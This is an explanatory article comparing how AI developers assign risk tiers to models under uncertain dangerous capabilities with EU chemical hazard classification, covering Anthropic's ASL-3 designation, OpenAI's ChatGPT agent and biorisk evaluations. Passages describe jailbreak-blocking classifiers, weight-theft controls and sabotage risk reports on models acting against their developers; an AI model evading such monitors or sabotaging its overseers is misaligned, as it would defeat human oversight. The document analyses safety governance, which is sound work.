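# Assigning AI models to risk tiers when dangerous capabilities are uncertain: what chemical classification can teach

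## What does it mean to classify something before its dangers are known?

Companies that build large AI models sort them into risk tiers, which determine the safeguards each model must have. The tier depends on whether the model has certain dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and since 2025 developers have often had to pick a tier without knowing whether it does. Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem for much longer. Many substances go on sale before their toxicity is fully known, and someone still has to decide whether the label should warn of poison, burns or cancer. Chemical law has detailed rules for making that decision, and AI developers may be able to use some of them.

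In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. It had released all its earlier models under the weaker ASL-2 Standard. The ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but applied them anyway. This is a precautionary designation, in which a developer applies a higher tier's safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, even though it has not found that the model has it.

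A chemical supplier may also have to classify a substance before anyone knows whether it causes cancer in people. EU law forbids testing on people for classification, according to *Introductory Guidance on the CLP Regulation* (2019), the European Chemicals Agency's guide to the main EU law on classifying chemicals. If nobody has studied exposed workers either, the evidence may be little more than tumours in rats. The supplier cannot wait for human cases, because it must classify the substance before putting it on the market. Animal data alone can be enough to place a substance in the lowest of the three carcinogenicity categories, which is for suspected carcinogens.

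### What a tier does

A tier matters because of the duties attached to it. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviews how organisations classify AI systems in order to govern them. It starts from the philosopher John Dewey's idea that people group things to help them act towards some end. Some organisations use a yes-or-no test (the Switch), some rank systems by the risks they pose, as risk tiers do (the Ladder), and some score them on several features (the Matrix). According to the paper, a good classification is fit for its purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. Stability is the hardest of these to achieve when evidence is thin, because a tier based on three ambiguous tests may change after a fourth.

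In chemical regulation, the duties usually start after someone identifies a hazard that meets the written criteria for a class. They can also start because no one can rule a danger out. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model could stay at ASL-2 only if the company showed that the model's abilities fell far enough below the threshold for dangerous capability, which is what developers mean by ruling out a capability. Otherwise, the company would act "as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, the company anticipated "a substantial period" in which it would still be unable to rule out the risk, even though models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold.

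The instruction to act as though the model had crossed the line is a default, meaning a rule about what to assume when data are missing or inconclusive. Every classification system has defaults, even if nobody wrote them down, because without a written rule for missing data, an untested item stays in whatever category it started in.

Chemical law also separates hazard from risk. Hazard is a substance's intrinsic capacity to cause harm. Risk also depends on exposure, because it includes how likely and how large the harm is in use. Acid in a locked store has the same hazard as acid in a kitchen cupboard but a much smaller risk. Chemical classification is based on hazard alone, as is pesticide classification in the *Pesticide Registration Toolkit*, a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

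AI tiering mixes hazard and risk. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Whether a model has reached it is close to a hazard question, so Anthropic required tests on versions of the model without the safety training that might hide an ability behind refusals. Setting the threshold was a judgement about risk, because the company defined it as a level at which keeping only the existing safeguards would mean "a meaningful increase in the level of risk".

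A risk tier assigned on incomplete evidence can be too high or too low. If it is too high, the developer has to implement safeguards that aren't needed, and users have to put up with them. For ASL-3, the safeguards use extra computing on ordinary requests, block some questions from people with legitimate reasons to ask, and involve a security effort that Anthropic expected to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. If the tier is too low, the developer releases a dangerous model with weak protection. That error can be harder to detect, because users complain about needless blocks, but a missing safeguard may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

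A little arithmetic shows how the costs bear on the choice. Let *p* be the probability that the capability is present, *H* the cost of a needlessly high tier and *L* the cost of a tier that is too low. The higher tier has an expected error cost of (1 − *p*)*H*, and the lower tier one of *pL*. The higher tier is therefore the better bet whenever

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

If missing the danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the higher tier is right as soon as the probability of danger passes 1%. But for a novel model or an unstudied substance, nobody knows *p* or *L*, and reasonable people's estimates of them can differ by orders of magnitude. A written default settles in advance which error to prefer, so the classifier doesn't have to invent the numbers under the pressure of a launch date.

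### How AI developers assign tiers

Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks. Anthropic described its numbered safety levels as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels, which are standards for handling dangerous biological materials. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic tied its levels to a series of capability thresholds, with stricter requirements at each step.

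AI developers borrowed loosely from biosafety levels, which are sets of containment practices. A laboratory chooses a level after somebody has judged how dangerous the organism is. Biosafety levels gave developers a way to grade containment but much less help with judging danger, which has turned out to be harder. That is one reason to look at chemical classification as well.

By 2025 Anthropic's thresholds were fairly specific, and the safeguards a model needed depended on which threshold it reached. A model reached the lower CBRN threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. It then needed ASL-3 safeguards both for deployment, to prevent misuse, and for security, to prevent theft. The higher CBRN threshold covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced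 states. Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4, a standard the company had not yet defined. A separate threshold covered models able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It required ASL-3 security and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, but not the ASL-3 deployment safeguards.

The company decided its own cases, and no regulator had to agree. Staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before deploying a model, they shared that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. If the company could not yet meet a tier's requirements, the policy required temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, the company had to withdraw the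 model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also had to pause training of equally capable models until the required security was in place.

Anthropic (2026) has since revised the policy substantially, introducing version 3.0 in February 2026 and calling it a "voluntary framework". By version 3.4, in July, the main chapters of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and published risk reports, and the safety levels had moved to an appendix of notes. GovAI thought the roadmap and reports were valuable for transparency but still relied largely on self-reporting, and it worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The 2025 text governed the release of Claude Opus 4, so that version shows how a threshold and a default worked on a real model.

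### How chemicals get their classes

In 2002, the United Nations adopted the first edition of its Globally Harmonized System (GHS) for classifying chemicals, to make trade easier while protecting health and the environment. The GHS sets out criteria, and countries write them into their own law with some variation. The EU did so through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2008), known as the CLP Regulation, on classification, labelling and packaging. It took effect in January 2009, binds suppliers in every industrial sector, and is still in force, in a consolidated version dated 1 May 2026.

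A hazard class names a kind of harm, such as flammability, skin corrosion or carcinogenicity, and most classes are divided into categories. The EU adopted all the UN's classes but not all the categories. Acute toxicity has five categories in the UN system and four in the EU's (ECHA, 2025), so the same evidence can give a mildly toxic substance a class in one jurisdiction and none in another. The EU has also added its own classes, and suppliers have until 1 May 2028 to apply the newest ones to mixtures already on the market, according to *Addition of New Hazard Classes to the CLP Regulation*, a page from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA).

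As in AI, the supplier usually decides how to classify its product. Under self-classification, a manufacturer or importer applies the criteria to its own product, whatever the quantity. Two suppliers can classify the same substance differently because their products contain different impurities or because they interpret the evidence differently. ECHA's public inventory shows these disagreements, and the law requires the companies to make every effort to resolve them.

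For some hazards, the EU decides the classification instead. This is called harmonised classification. It is set in law, and ECHA's *Tips for users of chemicals in the workplace* says "you must use it". It applies mainly to substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, and to those that sensitise the airways. For the active substances in pesticides and biocides, it normally covers every hazard. A national authority, or in some cases a company, submits a proposal. Interested parties comment, and a committee of experts at ECHA has up to 18 months to form an opinion, which then goes to the European Commission. The AI policies described above have no equivalent to harmonised classification.

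A chemical's class determines its label, including the pictograms, hazard statements and signal word "Danger" or "Warning", and obliges the supplier to give professional users a safety data sheet. ECHA also lists more than twenty other areas of EU law that a classification may trigger, including rules on carcinogens at work, protections for pregnant and young workers, limits on how much hazardous material a site can store, and requirements for cosmetics and toys. Substances in the two higher categories for cancer, mutation or reproductive harm can also face restrictions on sale or a requirement for official authorisation. A solvent's classification, which may rest on rat studies, can therefore decide whether a factory has to redesign its ventilation.

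CLP requires little new evidence. Suppliers must gather the available information, check that it is adequate and reliable, and compare it with the criteria. They have to run new tests only for physical hazards such as explosiveness. *How does classification work?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the same exception. For health and environmental hazards, CLP permits new tests only after the supplier has exhausted other means, and animal tests only as a last resort. Those other means include read-across, which infers a substance's properties from data on similar substances.

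The duty to produce toxicity data comes mostly from a different law, REACH, which governs the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. How much data a company must supply depends largely on how many tonnes of the substance it makes or imports each year. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, the company must supply the full basic set of information if, among other conditions, the substance is likely to fall into one of the higher hazard categories for cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. A prediction of the substance's class therefore helps decide whether anyone has to collect the data for classifying it. Because the duty to produce data sits mostly in REACH, a supplier can meet every duty under CLP even if nobody has ever tested whether the substance causes cancer.

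Anthropic put both duties into one policy. It required comprehensive testing of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model tested this way. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure combining computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated progress in elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's full ability). The model's tier then depended on the results.

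### Weighing, assuming and revising

Deciding a class on incomplete evidence involves three separate questions, and arguments about caution often run them together.

One question is how to weigh the available evidence. Suppose a model answers written questions about viruses as well as a specialist, yet gives novices little help in a laboratory trial. The classifier has to decide which result counts for more and explain why. Chemical regulators use a method called weight of evidence, in which the classifier judges all the available information together, positive and negative, according to its quality and consistency. The CLP regulation, as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, has a separate article on evaluating hazard information.

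Classifiers must also decide what to assume where there is no evidence. Two classifiers can agree about the merits of every study and still choose different tiers, because one assumes danger where there are no studies and the other assumes safety. More skill at reading studies would not resolve their disagreement, which is about the default assumption and therefore about which error is worse.

Reclassification moves a substance or a model to a higher or lower class after a first decision. How easily this can be done affects how much of a burden the default class imposes. A company can tolerate a strict provisional tier more readily for three months than for ten years. CLP requires suppliers to take all reasonable steps to learn of new information, and to re-evaluate without undue delay once they have information they consider adequate and reliable.

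When the EU changed its chemical classification system, the old and new bands for acute toxicity overlapped, so officials could not always tell which new category an old classification belonged in. In those cases they assigned a minimum category and marked it with an asterisk. Suppliers had to apply at least that category, and had to use a more severe one if their data showed that it fitted better. Anyone reading the entry could see that the category was provisional and that a supplier's correction could only make it more severe. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic committed to continuing its CBRN evaluations and wrote that it "may remove or adjust" the ASL-3 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold, but the announcement set no date for deciding.

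## What have AI developers done when they could not rule out a dangerous capability?

Anthropic chose Claude Opus 4's tier under a written rule that put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep the weaker safeguards. OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later by a different argument. In 2026 Anthropic responded differently to the same kind of doubt about another capability, speeding up AI research.

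### The 2025 decision rule

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model needed full testing. Full testing was triggered by a fourfold rise in effective compute or by six months of progress in elicitation, meaning better prompting and software tools. A fourfold rise meant that the model improved on the relevant tasks by as much as the older model would have with four times the training compute. The elicitation trigger was cruder, counting calendar months because Anthropic had no way to measure how much improved prompting and software tools add to a model's abilities. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full testing at discretion.

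A model that met none of these conditions kept its tier without further testing. The company therefore assumed that a small step changed nothing important, but it assumed danger when a full test was inconclusive. The first assumption had a limit, because staff compared each model with the last fully tested one, so a run of small improvements would eventually trigger another full test.

In full testing, Anthropic's staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold unless widely accessible techniques for improving finished models advanced surprisingly fast. Anthropic wanted some safety margin because, in the months after testing, a customer might fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) or someone might steal it and improve it. It acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

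The case for staying at ASL-2 had four parts: threat models, evaluations, elicitation and forecasting. For the threat models, staff had to map the most likely and most damaging routes to harm, including who would attempt each one, how, and which missing ability held them back. They also had to argue convincingly that no untested route carried substantial risk. The evaluations had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Staff had to explain the scores and check that low ones reflected the model's limits and not a fault in the test.

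For elicitation, researchers had to try and fail to get useful help from the model using the resources of a realistic attacker, such as expert prompting and fine-tuning. For forecasting, they had to estimate how likely more training and better elicitation were to raise the scores before the next full test. Anthropic expected these forecasts to be informal and described the underlying questions as open research. Ideally, the whole process, including the decision, would take about a month.

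Much of this amounts to proving an absence, and someone can always think of another threat or try a cleverer prompt. Anthropic set no numerical pass mark for any of the four parts, so the outcome depended on how much doubt the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would accept. If the stakes were high, they would "likely" consult internal and external experts before deciding. Otherwise, experts could give feedback afterwards to improve later assessments.

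If the two were satisfied, the model would stay at ASL-2. If the model was only just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. If the two were not satisfied, the company would act as though the model had passed the threshold. It would then have to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not also need ASL-4. The footnote about a "substantial period" of being unable to rule out the risk applies to this step. Anthropic evidently expected such doubt to be common, and possibly to last a long time, and wrote the default with that in mind.

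The rule covered some dangers less fully than others. For cyber attacks, Anthropic had set no capability threshold and had committed only to keep assessing the danger, so there was nothing to rule out and no default to apply. For AI research, staff could take a shortcut and rule out both thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model passes that test, staff have to test for the full threshold, which is much vaguer.

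### Claude Opus 4

Before it had any test results for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found that they were necessary. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company made this decision after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its previous leading model. That model was far enough below the CBRN threshold to need only ASL-2 protections, but it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic wanted the stronger protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to get better at them with practice.

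The results for Claude Opus 4 then made it harder to argue for the lower tier. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the CBRN tests, and some outside experts found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold. These results did not establish that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help a science graduate build a weapon, but Anthropic could no longer show that it couldn't. The company added that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine which side they are on.

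Anthropic was able to rule out the need for the next tier up, ASL-4, for Claude Opus 4. Its policy required this check for any model released under ASL-3. The ASL-4 thresholds were much more demanding, such as substantially helping a state weapons programme that already has expert teams. A model may be able to teach a beginner a lot and still add little to what specialists know, so the company could plausibly rule out the higher threshold while remaining unsure about the lower one.

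This finding also mattered because Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standard. If the follow-up assessment had failed, the company would have had no finished safeguards to move up to, and under its own rules it could not have released the model. Assuming the worst at the CBRN-3 threshold, the one for helping people with basic training, used some computing power and irritated some users, but doing the same at the next threshold would have blocked the launch. Anthropic therefore had the most at stake in the ASL-4 finding, though that doesn't show the finding was wrong.

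The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers and block harmful material as it appears. To build them, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, acceptable uses that were close to prohibited ones, and clearly acceptable uses. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

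The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's protections. Experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would mostly need help over a long period, with many exchanges, so the safeguards did not aim to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of sarin. Anthropic also ran slower monitoring of past conversations, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and watched public forums and black markets for new ones. It planned to fix weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with legitimate needs could get exemptions from some of the blocking. The company wrote that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect", and its own testing had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks.

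Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are very large files, so this limit gives security staff time to notice someone copying them. The controls were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not states that single out Anthropic.

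They did not cover every employee either. The only substantive change in version 2.2 of the policy was to a footnote about insiders. According to Anthropic's version history, the previous text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard. The new text also excluded sophisticated insiders with no link to a state, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic published the revision and called it minor. Still, the change narrowed the standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether the company was fitting the tier to the safeguards it had.

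It is also not quite clear whether the designation was an obligation or a choice. Anthropic's announcement said that the company must apply a higher standard when it has not determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. But it also said that the company had "proactively decided" to use ASL-3 and that the policy "allows" it to err on the side of caution. The difference affects how a model can leave the tier. If the safeguards were an obligation, they should stay until Anthropic can show what it could not show in May, that the model is *sufficiently far below* the threshold. But the company wrote that it might lift them if it concluded that the model had *not surpassed* the threshold. A model just below the threshold would meet only this second, easier standard.

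### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI had to classify ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" of this, but it decided to treat the product as High and activated the safeguards for that level.

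OpenAI's earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was a little better. OpenAI argued that each recent improvement might look minor in isolation, but that together such improvements can take a model over the threshold. A developer that asks only whether the latest improvement was large can go from a clearly safe model to a clearly dangerous one without ever finding a reason to act. OpenAI sensibly avoided this by acting when it was close to the threshold, though the point it chose was admittedly somewhat arbitrary.

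The two companies reached the same kind of designation for different reasons. Anthropic's rule applied because the company could not prove that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI argued from mixed results that its model was probably near the threshold. The agent beat earlier models on some biology tests but not on others. A rule like Anthropic's is stricter as written, because it covers a model that nobody has managed to test properly. An argument from a trend, like OpenAI's, needs comparable results from a series of earlier models, so it would be of little use for a new developer's first model or after a sudden jump in ability.

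OpenAI's treatment of cyber attacks in the same document shows that the possibility of hidden ability was not enough by itself to trigger precaution. OpenAI warned that its tests for both biology and cyber attacks probably understated what the model could do, since better prompting or further training might draw out more. Yet it classified the agent as below High for cyber attacks, where the agent performed about as well as o3, an earlier model that was also below High. Biology differed in that recent models had been close to the threshold.

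The High designation also covered chemical weapons, although OpenAI had concentrated its testing on biology. It considered biological threats potentially more severe and used the biology results as indicators for the whole category. Inferring chemical risk from biology results may well be cautious when the biology result is High, because the safeguards then cover chemistry too. A low biology result is less reassuring about chemistry, since a model could be weak in biology and still good at chemistry.

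### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level remote researcher's job. It also wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic had anticipated this when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, and promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report examines the risk that a model might act against the people who develop or use it. On 10 February 2026, the company published one for Claude Opus 4.6 because it did not want to rely solely on its judgement that the model was below the threshold.

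Anthropic had changed Claude Opus 4's tier because of doubt, but it kept Claude Opus 4.6 in the same tier and did a version of the work that the higher tier would have required. This approach has considerable merit. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already built for Claude Opus 4, and the written argument about models pursuing their own goals, for which the sabotage report was a fair substitute. The report also gave readers a detailed argument about the risk, which is probably more useful to them than a label.

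But this result is hard to reconcile with the default in the 2025 policy, which required Anthropic to act as though a model had passed a threshold whenever it could not make the required showing. A company that finds ruling out harder and more subjective each time will eventually be unable to do it. Anthropic judged that it had not reached that point, but the policy did not define where that point was. Deciding whether the default applied was therefore as subjective as the assessment the default was supposed to replace. The sabotage report softened the consequences, but it existed only because Anthropic had separately promised to write it.

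### A threshold met in advance

By November 2026 Anthropic was working with a different threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff without costing much more than they do. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the baseline rate at which AI capabilities improve. The doubling counts only if automated research, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

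Anthropic had clarified in April that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, after readers pointed out that its wording could mean either. If researchers work twice as fast but are limited by computing power, capabilities may improve much less than twice as fast.

Models could fall clearly short of the first condition while the company was close to meeting the second. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers and did not cross the threshold. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models up to July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, according to Zinner. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97.

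That is 1.5% short of a doubling, a much finer difference than anyone can measure here. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking they had not.

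Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's review, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it did not consider that the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In a passage that Zinner quotes from the filing, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

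The two documents are compatible, as Zinner points out. The system card concerns one model, and the filing concerns where the company's research is going. Together, though, they depart quite far from assigning each model a tier, because the company had met a threshold that it did not think any particular released model had met. Earlier drafts of the filing also said that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but the company removed that sentence.

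Anthropic based its decision on expectations because much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the faster progress has already happened. If a safeguard has to be in place before the acceleration, waiting for the scores means deciding too late. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before.

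This is the reverse of what Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it applied the safeguards for a capability without finding that the capability was present. In 2026 it made the finding before the capability had shown up in its models, and told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy at the time listed plans for this situation, including recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both employees and AI systems. It also planned security research and systematic assessments of whether its models behave as intended. The more demanding measures were recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

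Outsiders can do little to check a finding that depends on forecasts. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Zinner, the material METR could not discuss included forecasts for future models. The prospectus does not name the models Anthropic has in mind, or specify how much acceleration the company expects or when. It also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on its accuracy.

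### Objections to these decisions

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's decisions in close cases are "ultimately a function of vibes". The company gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately better than the old one, and then decides whether that is enough. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good and agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but disagreed with Anthropic about AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

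That range makes a confident "not met" hard to defend, and Anthropic did not quite offer one, since it called its assessment of the model uncertain. The harder question for the company is why uncertainty led to different results. In May 2025, Anthropic treated a model as over the threshold because it was unsure, but it found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be under the threshold despite being unsure about that model too. This did not breach the old rule, because Anthropic had rewritten its policy in between, but it shows how much the result depended on which conclusion the company had to justify.

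Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to say what score would have triggered the biology threshold. Otherwise, each model could improve modestly on the last, and no single result would seem to require action. OpenAI tried to solve this problem for ChatGPT agent by treating nearness to the threshold as sufficient. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reaches a similar view of an earlier model. Its reviewers agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably did not meet the higher threshold, but thought the evaluation would probably be too shallow for more powerful models. They asked for new tests developed with third parties, larger studies with human participants, and independent risk assessments.

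Another objection, specific to precautionary designations, is that they let a company avoid making a finding. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it was still evaluating whether Claude Opus 4 needed it. By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the same review, Anthropic was treating several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. Treating a model as dangerous brings in the safeguards, which matters most for safety, but it doesn't commit the company to a claim that someone could test and find to be wrong. If developers never say which models crossed a threshold, nobody can learn how well the tests predicted it.

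Anthropic's reasons for the precautionary step seem strong around a launch. Evaluations near a threshold take time, and a company that waits for certainty must either delay a useful model or release it with too little protection. The reasons get weaker in the months after. A developer content with its safeguards has little incentive to pay for an expensive study that might only confirm that they were needed.

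The missing ASL-4 standard is harder to excuse. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying any model that reached it. It planned to add details of ASL-4 in a future update. The next version was the February 2026 rewrite, which moved the safety levels to an appendix. Anthropic had said it did not specify safeguards far ahead because it could not anticipate what would suit models well beyond the current frontier. That is a fair engineering point, but a developer can only move up a tier by default if somebody has written the standard for the next tier.

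## Why do capability tests so often fail to settle the tier?

Anthropic had plenty of data on Claude Opus 4, but none of it measured whether someone with a science degree could use the model to make and deploy a weapon, which is what the threshold describes. The model's system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a model, covers question sets, long computer-based tasks, expert interviews and a controlled trial with people. Some of the results were alarming and others reassuring. By February 2026 Anthropic was calling this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high.

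Most of the evidence is about biology.

### Exam questions

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, consists of questions about laboratory virology, many with images. In its hardest version, a model has to pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Experts answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. Anthropic used that average as its threshold for concern, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company had kept at ASL-2, had already beaten it. Anthropic therefore considered the test saturated, meaning that so many models pass that a pass is no longer informative. Anthropic later reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

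ChatGPT agent's results were less uniform. OpenAI tested it on 350 virology questions, where every model tested beat the average human score of 40%. OpenAI also added serious errors to 108 published laboratory protocols and asked the agent what had gone wrong. It scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs. A third set of questions covered tacit knowledge, the know-how that people in a field rarely write down. The agent beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Whether the agent was as good as an expert depended on the questions and on which expert score OpenAI compared it with.

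Shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests reflect an amateur's chances of developing a weapon at all. Someone can know why a cell culture died and still be unable to keep one alive. A model that answers an expert's well-phrased question may also be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

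### The yellow line

Anthropic's staff have used the term "yellow line" for a test score above which they can no longer rule a capability out. It is deliberately set below the "red line", the capability threshold itself, because the tests are easier than the real task. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon ought to do well on virology questions, so a poor score is good evidence that a model lacks this ability. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model has it, since the model may know virology and still fail at other parts of the task.

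Suppose every model with the dangerous capability would pass a certain test, but 60% of models without it would pass too. A developer who initially sees a 20% chance that a model has the capability should lower that estimate to zero if the model fails, but raise it only to about 29% if it passes. Lowering it to zero is justified only if the testers drew out everything the model could do.

Some tests have a second, higher threshold, meant to show that the capability is present. In two long tasks on obtaining a pathogen, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the need for ASL-3 and scores above 80% as ruling it in, with further testing for anything between. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five attempts allowed. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it did better than experts on only 17. The threshold for concern was 27, and an older model had reached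 18. Anthropic put little trust in this result because human graders had scored it inconsistently. Although the model had passed the upper threshold on one of the pathogen tasks, Anthropic still did not conclude that it had the capability.

### Asking experts

Experts can follow up a vague answer and notice a subtle mistake, which a fixed question set can't do. OpenAI's evidence on whether ChatGPT agent would help novices came largely from experts, and it did not run a controlled trial with novices. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields the most. They thought undergraduates would still lack practical skills and judgement, and that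 the agent's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

That is useful, but it is seven people's opinion of what would happen to somebody else. Experts may also systematically misjudge novices. When over a dozen specialists tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, several came to think that it was most helpful in the subjects the user knew least about. Anthropic reported that one of them warned that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to spot errors outside one's own field.

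Experts also disagree. Anthropic had experts rate Claude Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. On a panel that small, the dissenter could be right or could have had trouble using the software that day, and no one can tell which from the scores.

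### Trials on paper

An uplift trial measures something closer to what the thresholds describe, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. Few developers had run one when Claude Opus 4 came out. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one trial, Anthropic's, among seven developers.

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The average score was 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet and 2.53 times for Opus, though all participants made critical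 mistakes.

Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable, and 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but the company thought it too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out the danger. That caution seems right for groups of this size. If the ± figures describe the spread between participants, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are margins of error on the averages, the interval is wider.

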